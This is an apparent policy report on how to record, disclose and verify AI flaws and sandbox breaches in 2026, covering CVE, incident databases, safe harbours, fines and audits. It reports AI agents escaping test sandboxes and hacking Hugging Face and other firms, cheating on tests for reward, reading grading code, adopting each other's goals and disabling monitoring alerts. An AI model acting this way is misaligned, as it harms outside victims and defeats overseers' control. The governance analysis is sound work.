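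For each flaw, Anthropic's dashboard publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description, so that the details are not stored in public. Nobody can feasibly work out the flaw from the code, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and check that the company has not changed the text. By 2 November the dashboard had 7,349 entries. An AI developer could use the same method to commit to an account of a breach before a fix was ready. The hash would not help anyone fix the flaw, so the developer would still have to send the details directly to whoever could.

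## What a common database of AI flaws would record

CVE assigns numbers to software weaknesses that a supplier can fix. Some of the weaknesses behind the 2026 breaches were of this kind, but others lay in the setup of a test or in a model's learned behaviour. An AI database would therefore need a broader category than "vulnerability". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "flaw" as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety, security or other unwanted effects. This definition includes flaws that have not yet hurt anyone and flaws that involve no attacker.

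### Which causes fit a CVE record

| Cause | Example | Does a CVE record fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in sandbox, proxy or agent software | JFrog's package software at OpenAI | Yes |
| A misconfigured test | Irregular's machines | No, because the machines are not a public product |
| Internet access allowed on purpose | AISI's July tests | No, because the software worked as intended |
| A model's tendency to cheat or overreach | OpenAI's agents looking for test answers | No |
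| A weakness shared by several developers' models | A jailbreak that works on all of them | No, unless the models share faulty code |

The CVE system worked well for JFrog's flaws. JFrog released a fix for all customers of Artifactory, its package software, according to its *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). On 27 July, JFrog published several records, including MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921* (2026), which lists the product and the type of weakness. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the release notes credited OpenAI with eight numbered flaws. Any company running Artifactory could look up the numbers and install the update without knowing anything about Hugging Face.

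But those records did not show which flaw the agents had used to escape. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* reported that neither company had confirmed whether the published flaws were the ones the agents had used. The one-sentence description in NVD's *CVE-2026-66014*, another Artifactory entry from the summer, does not mention an AI agent.

Irregular's open connections have no public record, although they affected three developers. In August, OpenAI joined Anthropic and Meta with a statement, quoted by Willison (2026), that a fictional target in one of Irregular's tests had the same name as a real domain and that its model had exploited the real website. Anthropic had described the same kind of coincidence at Irregular the week before. The two companies may have been describing the same faulty test, but outsiders can't tell because the test has no public identifier.

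A model's habits are even harder to fit into a list of software flaws. OpenAI identified four that contributed to the Hugging Face breach: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. Before the breach, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the breach. JFrog can't patch a model's habits, but another developer could use the finding, for instance by removing tasks that no model has ever solved or by letting its agents give up.

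### One AI tool's CVE record

CVE-2025-59532 concerns Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. A sandbox is supposed to limit where Codex can write files. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could instead accept a location the model had chosen, even one outside the folder where the user had started work. GitHub reserved the number on 17 September 2025 and published the record five days later, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025).

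| Field | Entry | What an AI database could add |
|---|---|---|
| Affected product | Codex CLI 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 | Which models chose locations outside the folder |
| Type of weakness | Improper input validation | That a sandbox had failed to contain an agent |
| Severity | 8.6, high | How often it happened in ordinary use |
| Fix | Install a later version | How to check for files the agent had already changed |

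This record is useful to a Codex user, who needs little more than the version numbers and the fix, but its gaps matter more to someone studying agents. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) lists the type as CWE-20, the same label given to Log4Shell, so a search by type would not separate sandbox failures from thousands of unrelated mistakes. NVD has marked its own analysis "Deferred" and last changed the entry on 15 April 2026, the day NIST stopped trying to process every record.

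GCVE's copy also includes a May 2026 forecast that put the chance of attackers exploiting the flaw within 30 days at 0.085%. The forecast doesn't cover cases where an agent writes outside its folder to help complete its task. In a sandbox, the flaw may be more likely to cause trouble this way than through an attack.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Repeating the same steps on the same version of a program usually gives the same result, but an AI model may behave well in one run and badly in the next. In July, AISI's agents overstepped in only 10 of 122 runs.

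If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of runs, a tester who does *n* independent runs has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of never seeing it. At AISI's overall rate of 8.2%, a tester who stopped after 20 runs would have an 18% chance of finding nothing. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, about one run in 23,500, a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one breach. A record marked only "affected" or "not affected" would therefore mislead people. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) recommends that reports on a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. A report on an agent would also need the number of runs.

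Version numbers are also less informative for AI. Longpre and colleagues note that Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and that people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. A developer can also change a hosted model's instructions or filters without renaming it, so an accurate record may soon describe a system that no longer exists. Test conditions matter too. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its July incidents, so a record that named only "Mythos 5" would have alarmed customers about a set-up they couldn't use.

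A flaw in an AI model may have no patch. A developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but this may only make the behaviour rarer, and measuring the change takes more testing. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both could be right, since blocking a known type of jailbreak is easier than changing what a model does when it gets stuck on a task.

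Finally, Longpre and Appel point out that a flaw in one developer's model often turns up in another's. Two models can share a tendency without sharing any code. Because each developer has to correct its own model, CVE's counting rules would probably split such a flaw into several entries and hide the connection. However, the evidence that flaws transfer is stronger for jailbreaks than for conduct in sandboxes. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions in AISI's tests, which suggests that models can behave very differently in the same environment.

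### What the existing databases hold

Four public or semi-public systems already collect AI incidents or flaws. The field counts below come from Longpre and colleagues' comparison of 12 reporting systems.

| System | What it accepts | Required fields, and total | Shares reports with other bodies? | Known entries on sandbox breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 of 19 | No | At least six |
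| OECD monitor | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 of 29 | Yes | At least five, four of them about Hugging Face |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 of 13–19 | No | None apparent |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 of 53 | Yes | Unknown, as it offers no public disclosure |

The AI Incident Database covers alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). In October 2025, it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 supporting reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026). It has six entries on sandbox breaches: one for Hugging Face, four for Anthropic's models at Irregular and one for AISI.

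Human editors decide what counts as a separate incident. They linked one article, WIRED's *Anthropic Says Claude Hacked Into 3 Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), to three incident numbers, one for each victim. They record a similar event under an existing number, as a "variant", only if it has the same causes, harms and AI system.

The AI Incident Database's editors work mostly from news reports and company announcements, which limits what they can record. *Incident 1627* (2026) gives 30 July, the day of the announcement, as the incident date because Anthropic had not said when Opus 4.7 attacked the company. Anyone using the date field to measure the delay in disclosure would get zero days. *ExploitGym*, the entry on the Hugging Face case, lists the models and the test among the systems involved but not Artifactory, so an engineer searching the database for that software would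 probably miss the case.

The OECD's monitor gathers incidents and hazards automatically from news around the world, and AI writes its summaries. It has at least four entries on the Hugging Face breach:

- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, classes the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July, correctly places the attack on 11 to 13 July.
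- OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dated 26 July, places it on 22 July.
- OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), dated 23 August, combines it with the Meta and Anthropic cases, and could leave a reader thinking that all three companies' models had attacked Hugging Face.

Automatic collection is fast, since the first entry appeared on the day of OpenAI's announcement. But the one breach has four entries, so counting entries would overstate the number of breaches.

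AVID is closer to CVE. One of its 2026 reports reproduces a 2022 CVE record for an older flaw in Artifactory because companies use the product to build and deploy AI systems. This helps AI engineers find relevant software flaws, but it adds no flaw that CVE had missed. ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. Its incident form is the longest of the 12. MITRE shares the reports it receives with other organisations but doesn't disclose them publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether any concern an escaped agent.

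Even a perfect count of entries would not measure risk. Abraham and colleagues explain that the number of incidents in a media-based list depends on how often harm occurs, how widely people use the systems and how likely anyone is to report it. California requires self-driving car companies to report collisions and also has figures for miles driven, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. A similar rate for agents would require the number of test runs, which only developers and evaluators know.

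### What carries over from CVE

The OECD's four entries are a reason to use a common identifier. Names also change in translation. The automatically translated Japanese title of the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604* (2026) renders "Hugging Face" literally, as a face that hugs, so a search for the company's name might not find it. The number 1604 is the same in both languages. If the OECD, AVID and other lists all quoted it, readers would know that the entries described the same event.

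A shared set of flaw types would also be useful, but the database can start before that set is complete. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes and has applied none of them to every entry. They don't see having several schemes as a problem in itself, because classifying causes serves a different purpose from classifying harms. The five causes in the first table would be enough to begin sorting sandbox breaches, as long as an entry could have more than one.

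Each flaw also needs a named owner responsible for fixing it, and choosing one can be contentious. In August, the US start-up Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had reached the internet during a test. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over the model's behaviour and the test's configuration. According to Callahan's *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark*, Frontier Security blamed the model's missing guardrails, while AISI blamed the tester's configuration. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) places the test in the UK, possibly because AISI was involved in the dispute.

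A database can list the open connection as one flaw, owned by Frontier Security, and the model's conduct as another, owned by Moonshot, without anyone having to decide who was more to blame. Moonshot could only partly fix its flaw, because Kimi K3 is open-weight and Moonshot can't update the copies that other people already run.

The last field worth borrowing is an up-to-date status. A July record of Anthropic's incidents would now give the wrong number of cases and the wrong cause if nobody had revised it. For flaws in a model's behaviour, a status of "fixed" should also include a test result, such as no recurrences in 50,000 runs.

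### Two proposals for reporting AI flaws

In March 2025, 34 authors, including Longpre and Appel, proposed a standard AI Flaw Report. It would identify the system, the time, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violated, with tags to help the recipient set priorities. An AI Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, from training data suppliers to app makers. The center would also decide how long to wait before telling the public.

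Longpre and colleagues built a working version of the form, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The person reporting the flaw chooses who receives the file. In their survey, the researchers had found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both.

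FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, whose staff can assign CVE numbers and contact the affected suppliers, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Sending flaws that fit CVE to the center and the rest elsewhere is a sensible division of labour.

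FLARE-AI suits outsiders who find flaws in AI products already in use. Usually only the developer or evaluator running a test can see a sandbox breach in it, so a better public form would have revealed few of the 2026 cases. Longpre and colleagues describe FLARE-AI as a tool for coordination, not legal compliance. A mandatory regime could still adopt its file format so developers wouldn't have to describe the same breach differently to each recipient.

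Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, published in August 2026, concerns jailbreaks. They criticise most developers for having no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks, and the existing reward programmes for requiring researchers to sign secrecy agreements so broad that they cannot warn other affected companies. Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, usually by unpublished criteria. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

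The proposal has two tiers. In the first, developers would narrow their secrecy agreements, publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and regularly share jailbreak data and remedies with one another. In the second, which would come later, an independent clearing house would take in reports, grade them to a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help researchers publish and would release figures on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each developer took to fix them.

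The most useful feature of vulnerability databases for sandbox breaches, which developers have reason to play down, is a common severity scale. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, which Anthropic published after working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, is a starting point. Other features are harder to apply to sandbox breaches. A company can try a rival's jailbreak on its own model in minutes, but it may need the same test, software and network settings to check for a rival's sandbox breach. A database of sandbox flaws would therefore have to describe the environment in far more detail than a jailbreak report does.

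### A sample record

The example record below shows how an entry for the invented breach at the dental-supplies wholesaler might look 15 days after detection. No existing database uses this numbering.

| Field | Entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AIF-2027-0041 | Everyone |
| Type | Misconfigured evaluation environment; no barrier defeated | Everyone |
| Owner | The evaluator | Developers and evaluators |
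| Affected set-ups | All hacking tests on one group of machines from 9 February to 20 March, whichever model they used | The evaluator's clients |
| Severity | High: any agent on these machines could reach the public internet, and one copied about 2,000 customer records | Everyone |
| Frequency | One of 3,200 runs reached an outside system | Developers and evaluators |
| Evidence | The evaluator's network logs match the wholesaler's server logs | Summary for developers and evaluators; full logs for investigators |
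| Fix | Block outside connections, test for them before every run, and search the logs for the affected dates | Everyone |
| Status | Evaluator's machines fixed; three of five clients have finished searching | Developers and evaluators |
| Linked records | One incident, and one flaw for the agent's decision to continue; no CVE number | Everyone |

The severity entry records both what the fault made possible and what actually happened. If no agent had used the connection, the first part would be the same, and the other clients would have just as much reason to check their machines.

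The record leaves out how the agent got into the ordering system, because a developer checking for open connections doesn't need that information, though the wholesaler does. A separate record covers the agent's decision to continue, because the evaluator can close the connection in an afternoon, while the developer may need months to change the model. If both problems shared one status field, someone would mark the whole case as fixed too early or leave it open long after the machines were safe.

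### One database or linked lists

A single database would be easier to find and cheaper to run, and nobody would have to decide where a report belonged. But incidents and flaws don't match one to one. The Hugging Face breach involved several software flaws as well as the four habits that OpenAI identified. Conversely, faulty set-ups at Irregular led to four incidents at Anthropic and at least one each at Meta and OpenAI. If the database recorded only incidents, each of these records would need its own description of the fault, and an editor who learned something new about it would have to correct every one.

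Linking a list of incidents to a list of flaws avoids this. The incident list would record dates, victims and harm, and the flaw list would record causes, owners and fixes. Software flaws would keep their CVE numbers, which the flaw list would cite. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities already works in a similar way, by adding evidence of attacks to flaws that CVE has numbered.

Linked lists need somebody to maintain the links, and volunteers or automatic tools may not manage it. Connections are easily lost. The AI Incident Database, for example, did not list Artifactory among the systems involved at Hugging Face. A mandatory regime could require the developer to supply the links in its final report, when it knows the causes. A single form like FLARE-AI's could feed both lists, so that an engineer filing a report would not have to know the difference between them. Linked lists with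 a single reporting form therefore look better than a single database, provided the law pays for an editor.

### Open or restricted access

Anyone can read and download the whole AI Incident Database, so journalists, insurers and small developers can all learn from it. Full openness works less well for flaws that nobody has fixed, and even a closed collection of them would attract thieves. FLARE-AI avoids this problem by not storing reports centrally, but it therefore can't serve as the shared database.

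Agents being tested might also read the database. After getting online, some of OpenAI's agents read the published paper and code for the test they were taking, to find out how it would be graded. An agent in a similar position could look up a public record of a weakness in its own sandbox.

Restricting the whole database to members would create other problems. Only the largest companies might end up as members, and Longpre and colleagues note that these companies are already better placed to use machine-readable reports. Outsiders also could not see how many flaws remained open, or for how long.

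Setting access field by field, as in the sample record, deals with most of this. The public would see that a flaw existed, how serious it was and what operators should do. Every developer and evaluator running comparable tests, whatever its size, would see enough to check its own systems. Once the owner had fixed the flaw and the other users had finished checking, the editor could open the remaining technical fields, except for victims' names and anything that would still help an attacker. Flaws in a model's behaviour may never reach that point, so their restricted fields would need a review date instead.

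## Making reports candid and checking them

A developer that publishes a full account of a breach helps other companies avoid a similar one, but also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue or punish the developer. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. State attorneys general then demanded its records, including those of earlier incidents, and warned chief executive Sam Altman that failing to preserve documents could bring sanctions, according to Forkast. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In September OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency about such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

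The complaint California filed against OpenAI on 16 November draws partly on the company's own disclosures, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives two examples. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

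California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80. A loss of control need not mean a successful attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. A company lawyer could conclude from the case that it is safer to publish less, or that it is risky to publish only a third of what the company knows.

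A company that expects its records to be used in court can also keep fewer of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws lessons from nine industries, cites evidence that fear of litigation leads some firms to do this deliberately. A developer could search its old logs less thoroughly, or it could treat an escape as a research finding about how models behave and describe it in a paper months later, without naming a victim or meeting a reporting deadline.

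Vague rules make this easier. When US rules on reporting safety defects were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed, gave the regulator confusing answers and argued that the problems were unrelated to safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified.

### How aviation protects people who report

American aviation handles admissions of error separately from accident investigations. Since 1975, anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, has been able to report hazards and mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA does not regulate airlines, so people can report without confessing to the body that might punish them.

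The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the procedure. Suppose a pilot accidentally flies at the wrong altitude. The pilot sends NASA a report with an identification strip attached. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it without keeping a copy and removes identifying details from the rest of the report. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But the pilot can use the strip as proof of having reported, and the FAA will not impose a fine or suspension if four conditions are met:

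- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The system therefore gives those who report an easy way to protect themselves in case they are caught some other way. The words "should have known" would be useful in an AI law, because a developer that ignored its own logs could not claim that its reporting deadline had never started.

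FAA rules also forbid the agency from using the reports themselves in enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents with the reporter's name attached. In 2021 the FAA said NASA had never breached the system's confidentiality. NASA had received more than 2 million reports by 2023, an average of over 40,000 a year.

| | NASA's voluntary system | Mandatory accident reporting and investigation |
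|---|---|---|
| Typical event | A hazard, a close call or an accidental rule violation | A crash or serious collision |
| Who reports | Anyone | Airlines |
| Who handles it | NASA | The FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) |
| Reporter's identity | Removed | Known |
| Protection from FAA penalties | Yes, if the four conditions are met | None under NASA's programme |
| Closest AI equivalent | An open connection that no agent used | An agent inside a retailer's server |

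The last row shows the limits of the comparison. An agent entering someone else's server is closer to an accident than a close call, so a direct copy of NASA's system would not protect the developer that reported it. The five-year condition makes sense for an individual pilot, but a company running hundreds of thousands of tests could lose its protection after one violation and then have little reason to report the next.

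### When voluntary and mandatory channels work

Other industries have struggled to copy NASA's success. The US railway regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* doubts that AI developers would be much keener to take part. They compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. They also have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

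Voluntary reporting channels seem to work best for hazards and near misses, when reporters trust the recipient and the recipient can't punish them. A regulator may also prefer not to hear about failures that reflect badly on its own work, which is another reason to have a separate agency collect the reports.

Mandatory channels are better suited to serious harm. One analysis cited in the study estimates that 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database come from manufacturers that are legally required to submit them. Another found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the requirement deterred unsafe practices.

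Companies also respond to loopholes. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A law on sandbox breaches could have a similar weakness if it exempted "testing" without specifying whether the exemption ended when an agent left the test.

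Learning from incidents and punishing those responsible usually require separate systems, because learning depends on candour and the threat of a fine discourages it. A developer could be legally required to report an agent that reached an outsider, and have a separate channel for reporting faults that caused no harm. GovAI would make near-miss reports mandatory too. This is compatible with separating learning from punishment if the law does not punish companies for the near misses they report.

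The evidence from other industries is suggestive at best. The study did not assess the full costs and benefits of incident reporting. It also largely excluded security incidents, which may need different procedures, and a sandbox breach can be a security incident as well as a safety failure.

### What each protection costs

A safe harbour gives legal protection to a company that reports promptly and in good faith. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests shielding developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours, which is sensible because nobody yet knows how much more AI companies would disclose in return.

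The downside of a safe harbour depends on whose claims it blocks. If a state waives its own fine, the public loses some deterrence. If the law also blocks lawsuits by the dental-supplies wholesaler in the invented case, the wholesaler has to pay for repairs after a break-in it did nothing to cause. Stein and Harris (2025) argue in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* that liability lets injured members of the public hold AI companies to account. The FAA's waiver covers only fines and suspensions. An AI safe harbour could likewise reduce official penalties without limiting victims' right to compensation.

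A safe harbour should also cover honest mistakes that a company later corrects. California's November recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. A company reporting that quickly will sometimes get the facts wrong. It should lose the protection if it deliberately conceals facts, destroys evidence or fails to warn the affected party.

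Confidential filing protects trade secrets and lets engineers write more freely, but the public can't tell whether the regulator acted on a report. The affected party loses more than the public does if confidentiality keeps it from learning what the agent did. Lawmakers can prevent this by keeping the report to the government confidential while preserving the developer's separate duty to notify the affected party.

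Limits on using reports in court address the fear of lawsuits. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, in which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. Physicians may not act as they say they would in a survey, and an AI company has far more money at stake than a physician does.

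Such a limit should cover the report but not the facts behind it. The wholesaler could still demand the network logs and question witnesses, just as the FAA can act on a violation it discovers without NASA's help. A small company would still be at a disadvantage, because it would have to pay experts to reconstruct what the developer had already explained to the government.

Anonymised totals reveal the least about any one company. They can show that misconfigured tests are becoming more common, but not which evaluator keeps misconfiguring them, and they don't help a customer choose between two developers.

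Whistleblower protection helps when a company decides not to report at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended it, along with legal protection for outsiders who test AI models. This is the report that Stein and Harris criticised for neglecting liability. NPR reports that California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The November recommendations would extend the state's existing protections to contractors and former employees. That could matter for sandbox breaches because developers contract out some of their tests, but the wording would have to cover an evaluator's staff as well as the evaluator itself.

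Protecting whistleblowers places little burden on the public, but they may see only part of an event, and a mistaken allegation takes time to investigate. Formal protection may also fail to persuade people to report, since people in other industries fear being identified even when a reporting system is anonymous.

### When a fine deters silence

Penalties for not reporting work only if concealment costs a company more than disclosure. In the simplest calculation, the company multiplies the penalty by the chance of discovery and compares the result with the cost of disclosure. The maximum fine of $1 million used below comes from California's law, and the other inputs are assumptions.

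Suppose the fine for hiding a breach is $1 million, and a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody will discover one it has hidden. The expected fine is 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000, while reporting the breach would cost $2 million in legal fees, lost business and engineers' time. Silence would be cheaper even if discovery were certain, because the full fine is smaller than the cost of reporting.

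The simple version leaves out that a company usually suffers the costs of disclosure anyway if someone exposes the breach. With those costs included, the expected cost of silence is 0.2 × ($1 million + $2 million), or $600,000. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%.

| Assumed policy | Cost of reporting | Cost if caught hiding the breach | Chance of discovery needed to deter silence |
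|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $2 million | $3 million | 67% |
| $10 million fine | $2 million | $12 million | 17% |
| $1 million fine and a safe harbour | $0.5 million | $3 million | 17% |
| $10 million fine and a safe harbour | $0.5 million | $12 million | 4% |

In this example, a safe harbour that saves a company $1.5 million for reporting honestly works as well as a tenfold increase in the fine, but only if companies that stay silent get no protection. If most of that saving comes from cancelling compensation, the victim bears the cost of encouraging honest reports.

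The real incentive to report was weaker still for most of the 2026 breaches. California can fine a developer for failing to report an event only if it meets the law's definition, and officials said the Hugging Face breach did not. The state's lawsuit instead relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, as well as court orders. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would come to $400,000, though it might count them differently.

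A company can't knowingly hide a breach it has never found, so larger fines would give careless companies another reason not to look unless a minimum level of monitoring is also required. The table does not include this drawback.

### Finding breaches that nobody reported

California's SB 53 gives officials no systematic way to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was arguing against adopting the law nationally, but events in 2026 support its criticism. Reuters reports that developers often disclosed breaches weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

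*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report on carrying out SB 53, is more favourable to the law. It describes a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check what the companies say. But it concludes that California must strengthen its system for assessing AI and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of its authors has since joined Cal OES, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which may have to file them.

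California has begun to set up checks with new laws on independent audits and a register of auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the November recommendations would go further by requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would license auditors and could revoke their licences. Auditors would give regulators unredacted findings, UA.News reports. Officials might also assign auditors to companies, so that auditors would feel less pressure to please the companies they audit.

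The White House accord of 29 September also calls for an external auditor, an internal audit team and a board committee to oversee both. But it does not name the auditors or set technical standards for what they must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. No federal agency supervises compliance.

At the rate in Anthropic's first review, an auditor looking for hidden breaches would have only about a 4% chance of finding one by reading 1,000 randomly chosen test runs. The auditor would do better to search network logs for unexpected outside connections and then check how the company classified each one. IAPS suggests using approved auditors to detect misreporting, with legal sanctions for companies that misreport negligently or deliberately.

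Evaluators embedded in a company could see problems as they happen. Newsom's September order asked state agencies how to require external safety evaluators at AI companies, according to CalMatters. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot. It also alleges that the company detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. An embedded evaluator could have asked why nobody had stopped the run, and could have checked later whether the company reported the escape. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may start to share their assumptions, so the state would need to rotate them.

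Serious breaches also need independent investigation, as GovAI recommends. Neither the EU's rules nor the American state laws require it. GovAI says the voluntary investigations after the summer's breaches produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. CSET has proposed a permanent agency for the task.

The NTSB is a plausible model for such an agency because it investigates accidents but can't regulate or fine anyone. It lets outside experts and the organisations involved take part, which gives them access to information about the accident and therefore a reason to cooperate. An AI equivalent would need staff who understand agent tests, much as NASA employs pilots and former controllers to read its aviation reports. California's recommendations provide for an official investigation after every emergency shutdown, but most sandbox breaches would never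 lead to a shutdown order.

Investigators usually start with a known breach, but they can uncover others. Anthropic found its fourth incident at Irregular only while gathering material for METR. To make such discoveries possible, GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve. The attorneys general could warn OpenAI to preserve its records only after a breach, but a standing duty to keep logs would apply beforehand. GovAI also recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and checking that they carry out the plan.

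Reports from affected parties give regulators a source of information that developers don't control. In aviation, for example, researchers estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one main system, but at least 10 others contributed. Air traffic control staff supplied 7% of all reports and extra information on another 7%.

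A regulator could use the same overlap to estimate what share of breaches AI developers do not report. If affected parties reported ten breaches and developers had independently reported six of them, that would suggest developers report about 60% of breaches. Matching the two sets of reports requires the more reliable attribution of agents that GovAI recommends. The estimate would be too high if the breaches that victims notice are the ones developers are most likely to find and report.
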